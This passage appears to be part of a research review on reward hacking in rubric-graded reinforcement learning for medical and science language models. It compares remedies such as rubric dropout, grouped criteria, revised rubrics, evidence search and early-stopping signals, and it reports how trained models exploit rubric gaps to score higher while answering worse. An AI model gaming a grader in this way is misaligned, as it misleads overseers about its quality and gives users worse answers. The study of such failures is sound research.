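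Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the wording of the criteria but scored answers on a random selection of them at each training step. If a model learns that a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organised", and the reward omits half the criteria each time, the trick works on only half the steps. The same selection applies to every answer in a GRPO group, so their scores remain comparable.

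Randomly dropping criteria can be less effective when some of them overlap. If two criteria both reward an explanation of lactic acidosis, and the software drops each independently with a probability of 50%, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which gave better results in both medicine and science.

Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. When all the rubric criteria were used in training, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. When half the criteria were dropped, the average over those later steps was 30.1%. In science, dropping criteria raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

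Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In medicine, the best score during training was nearly the same with or without it. Stopping near step 240 would have produced a better medical model than using dropout for 600 steps. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the cheap judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

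Fan and Yoon revise the criteria after each stage of training. A language model proposes clearer wording based on recent answers from the model being trained. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Each revision must keep the original requirement and improve agreement with reference verdicts on separate cases. The judge also gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer can't get credit for content it lacks.

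Their method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a test about medical research papers, by 6 to 20 points over training with a fixed rubric, and HealthBench-Hard scores by about 2.5 to 3.2 points. The method also includes paired questions that differ in one fact and a separate reward for recoverable facts, so these gains do not measure the value of revising the wording alone. If a rubric is based on a published guideline, each revision would also need to be checked against it.

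*When Rubrics Fail* tested two ways to catch errors in facts that a rubric doesn't cover. Adding criteria for known types of error caught 90.6% of invented evidence, but the judge also flagged some real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Searching for evidence on each claim found about 78% of the planted errors in a sample where the rubric scores had tied, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the original answers.

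| Remedy | What it repairs | Evidence in medicine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Credit for unmet criteria | Exploitation rate of 15–21%, against 39–65%; one run each | Judges without the rubric still preferred the original model |
| Grouped criteria | Compensation within a group | Appropriateness of 36.8, against 26.0; three runs each | Still far below the untrained model's 54.1 |
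| One rating for the whole rubric | Compensation between criteria | Appropriateness of 36.7, against 26.0; three runs each | Hides how the judge weighed the criteria |
| Rubric dropout | Tricks that work at every training step | Late score of 30.1%, against 28.2%; one run each | Cannot add what the rubric omits |
| Revised rubrics and stricter credit | Vague criteria and credit for absent content | HealthBench-Hard up by 2.5 to 3.2 points | The gain combines several changes |
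| Search for evidence | False claims the rubric does not cover | Found about 78% of planted errors; no training | Many possible false alarms |

Changing the weights looks like the least promising approach. Besides the failed attempt to triple the weight of critical criteria, Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. This method scored 27.0% late in training, below the 28.2% for no remedy. They suggest that it concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

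The highest appropriateness score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 66.3, came from a model that never trained on a rubric reward. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers, each with the best rubric score of six attempts. Its appropriateness score was higher than the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. The model lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions, and the example answers may have been better than any it could have written itself. But a rubric that only picks the best of six finished answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit the rubric's gaps than one that scores every attempt over hundreds of training steps.
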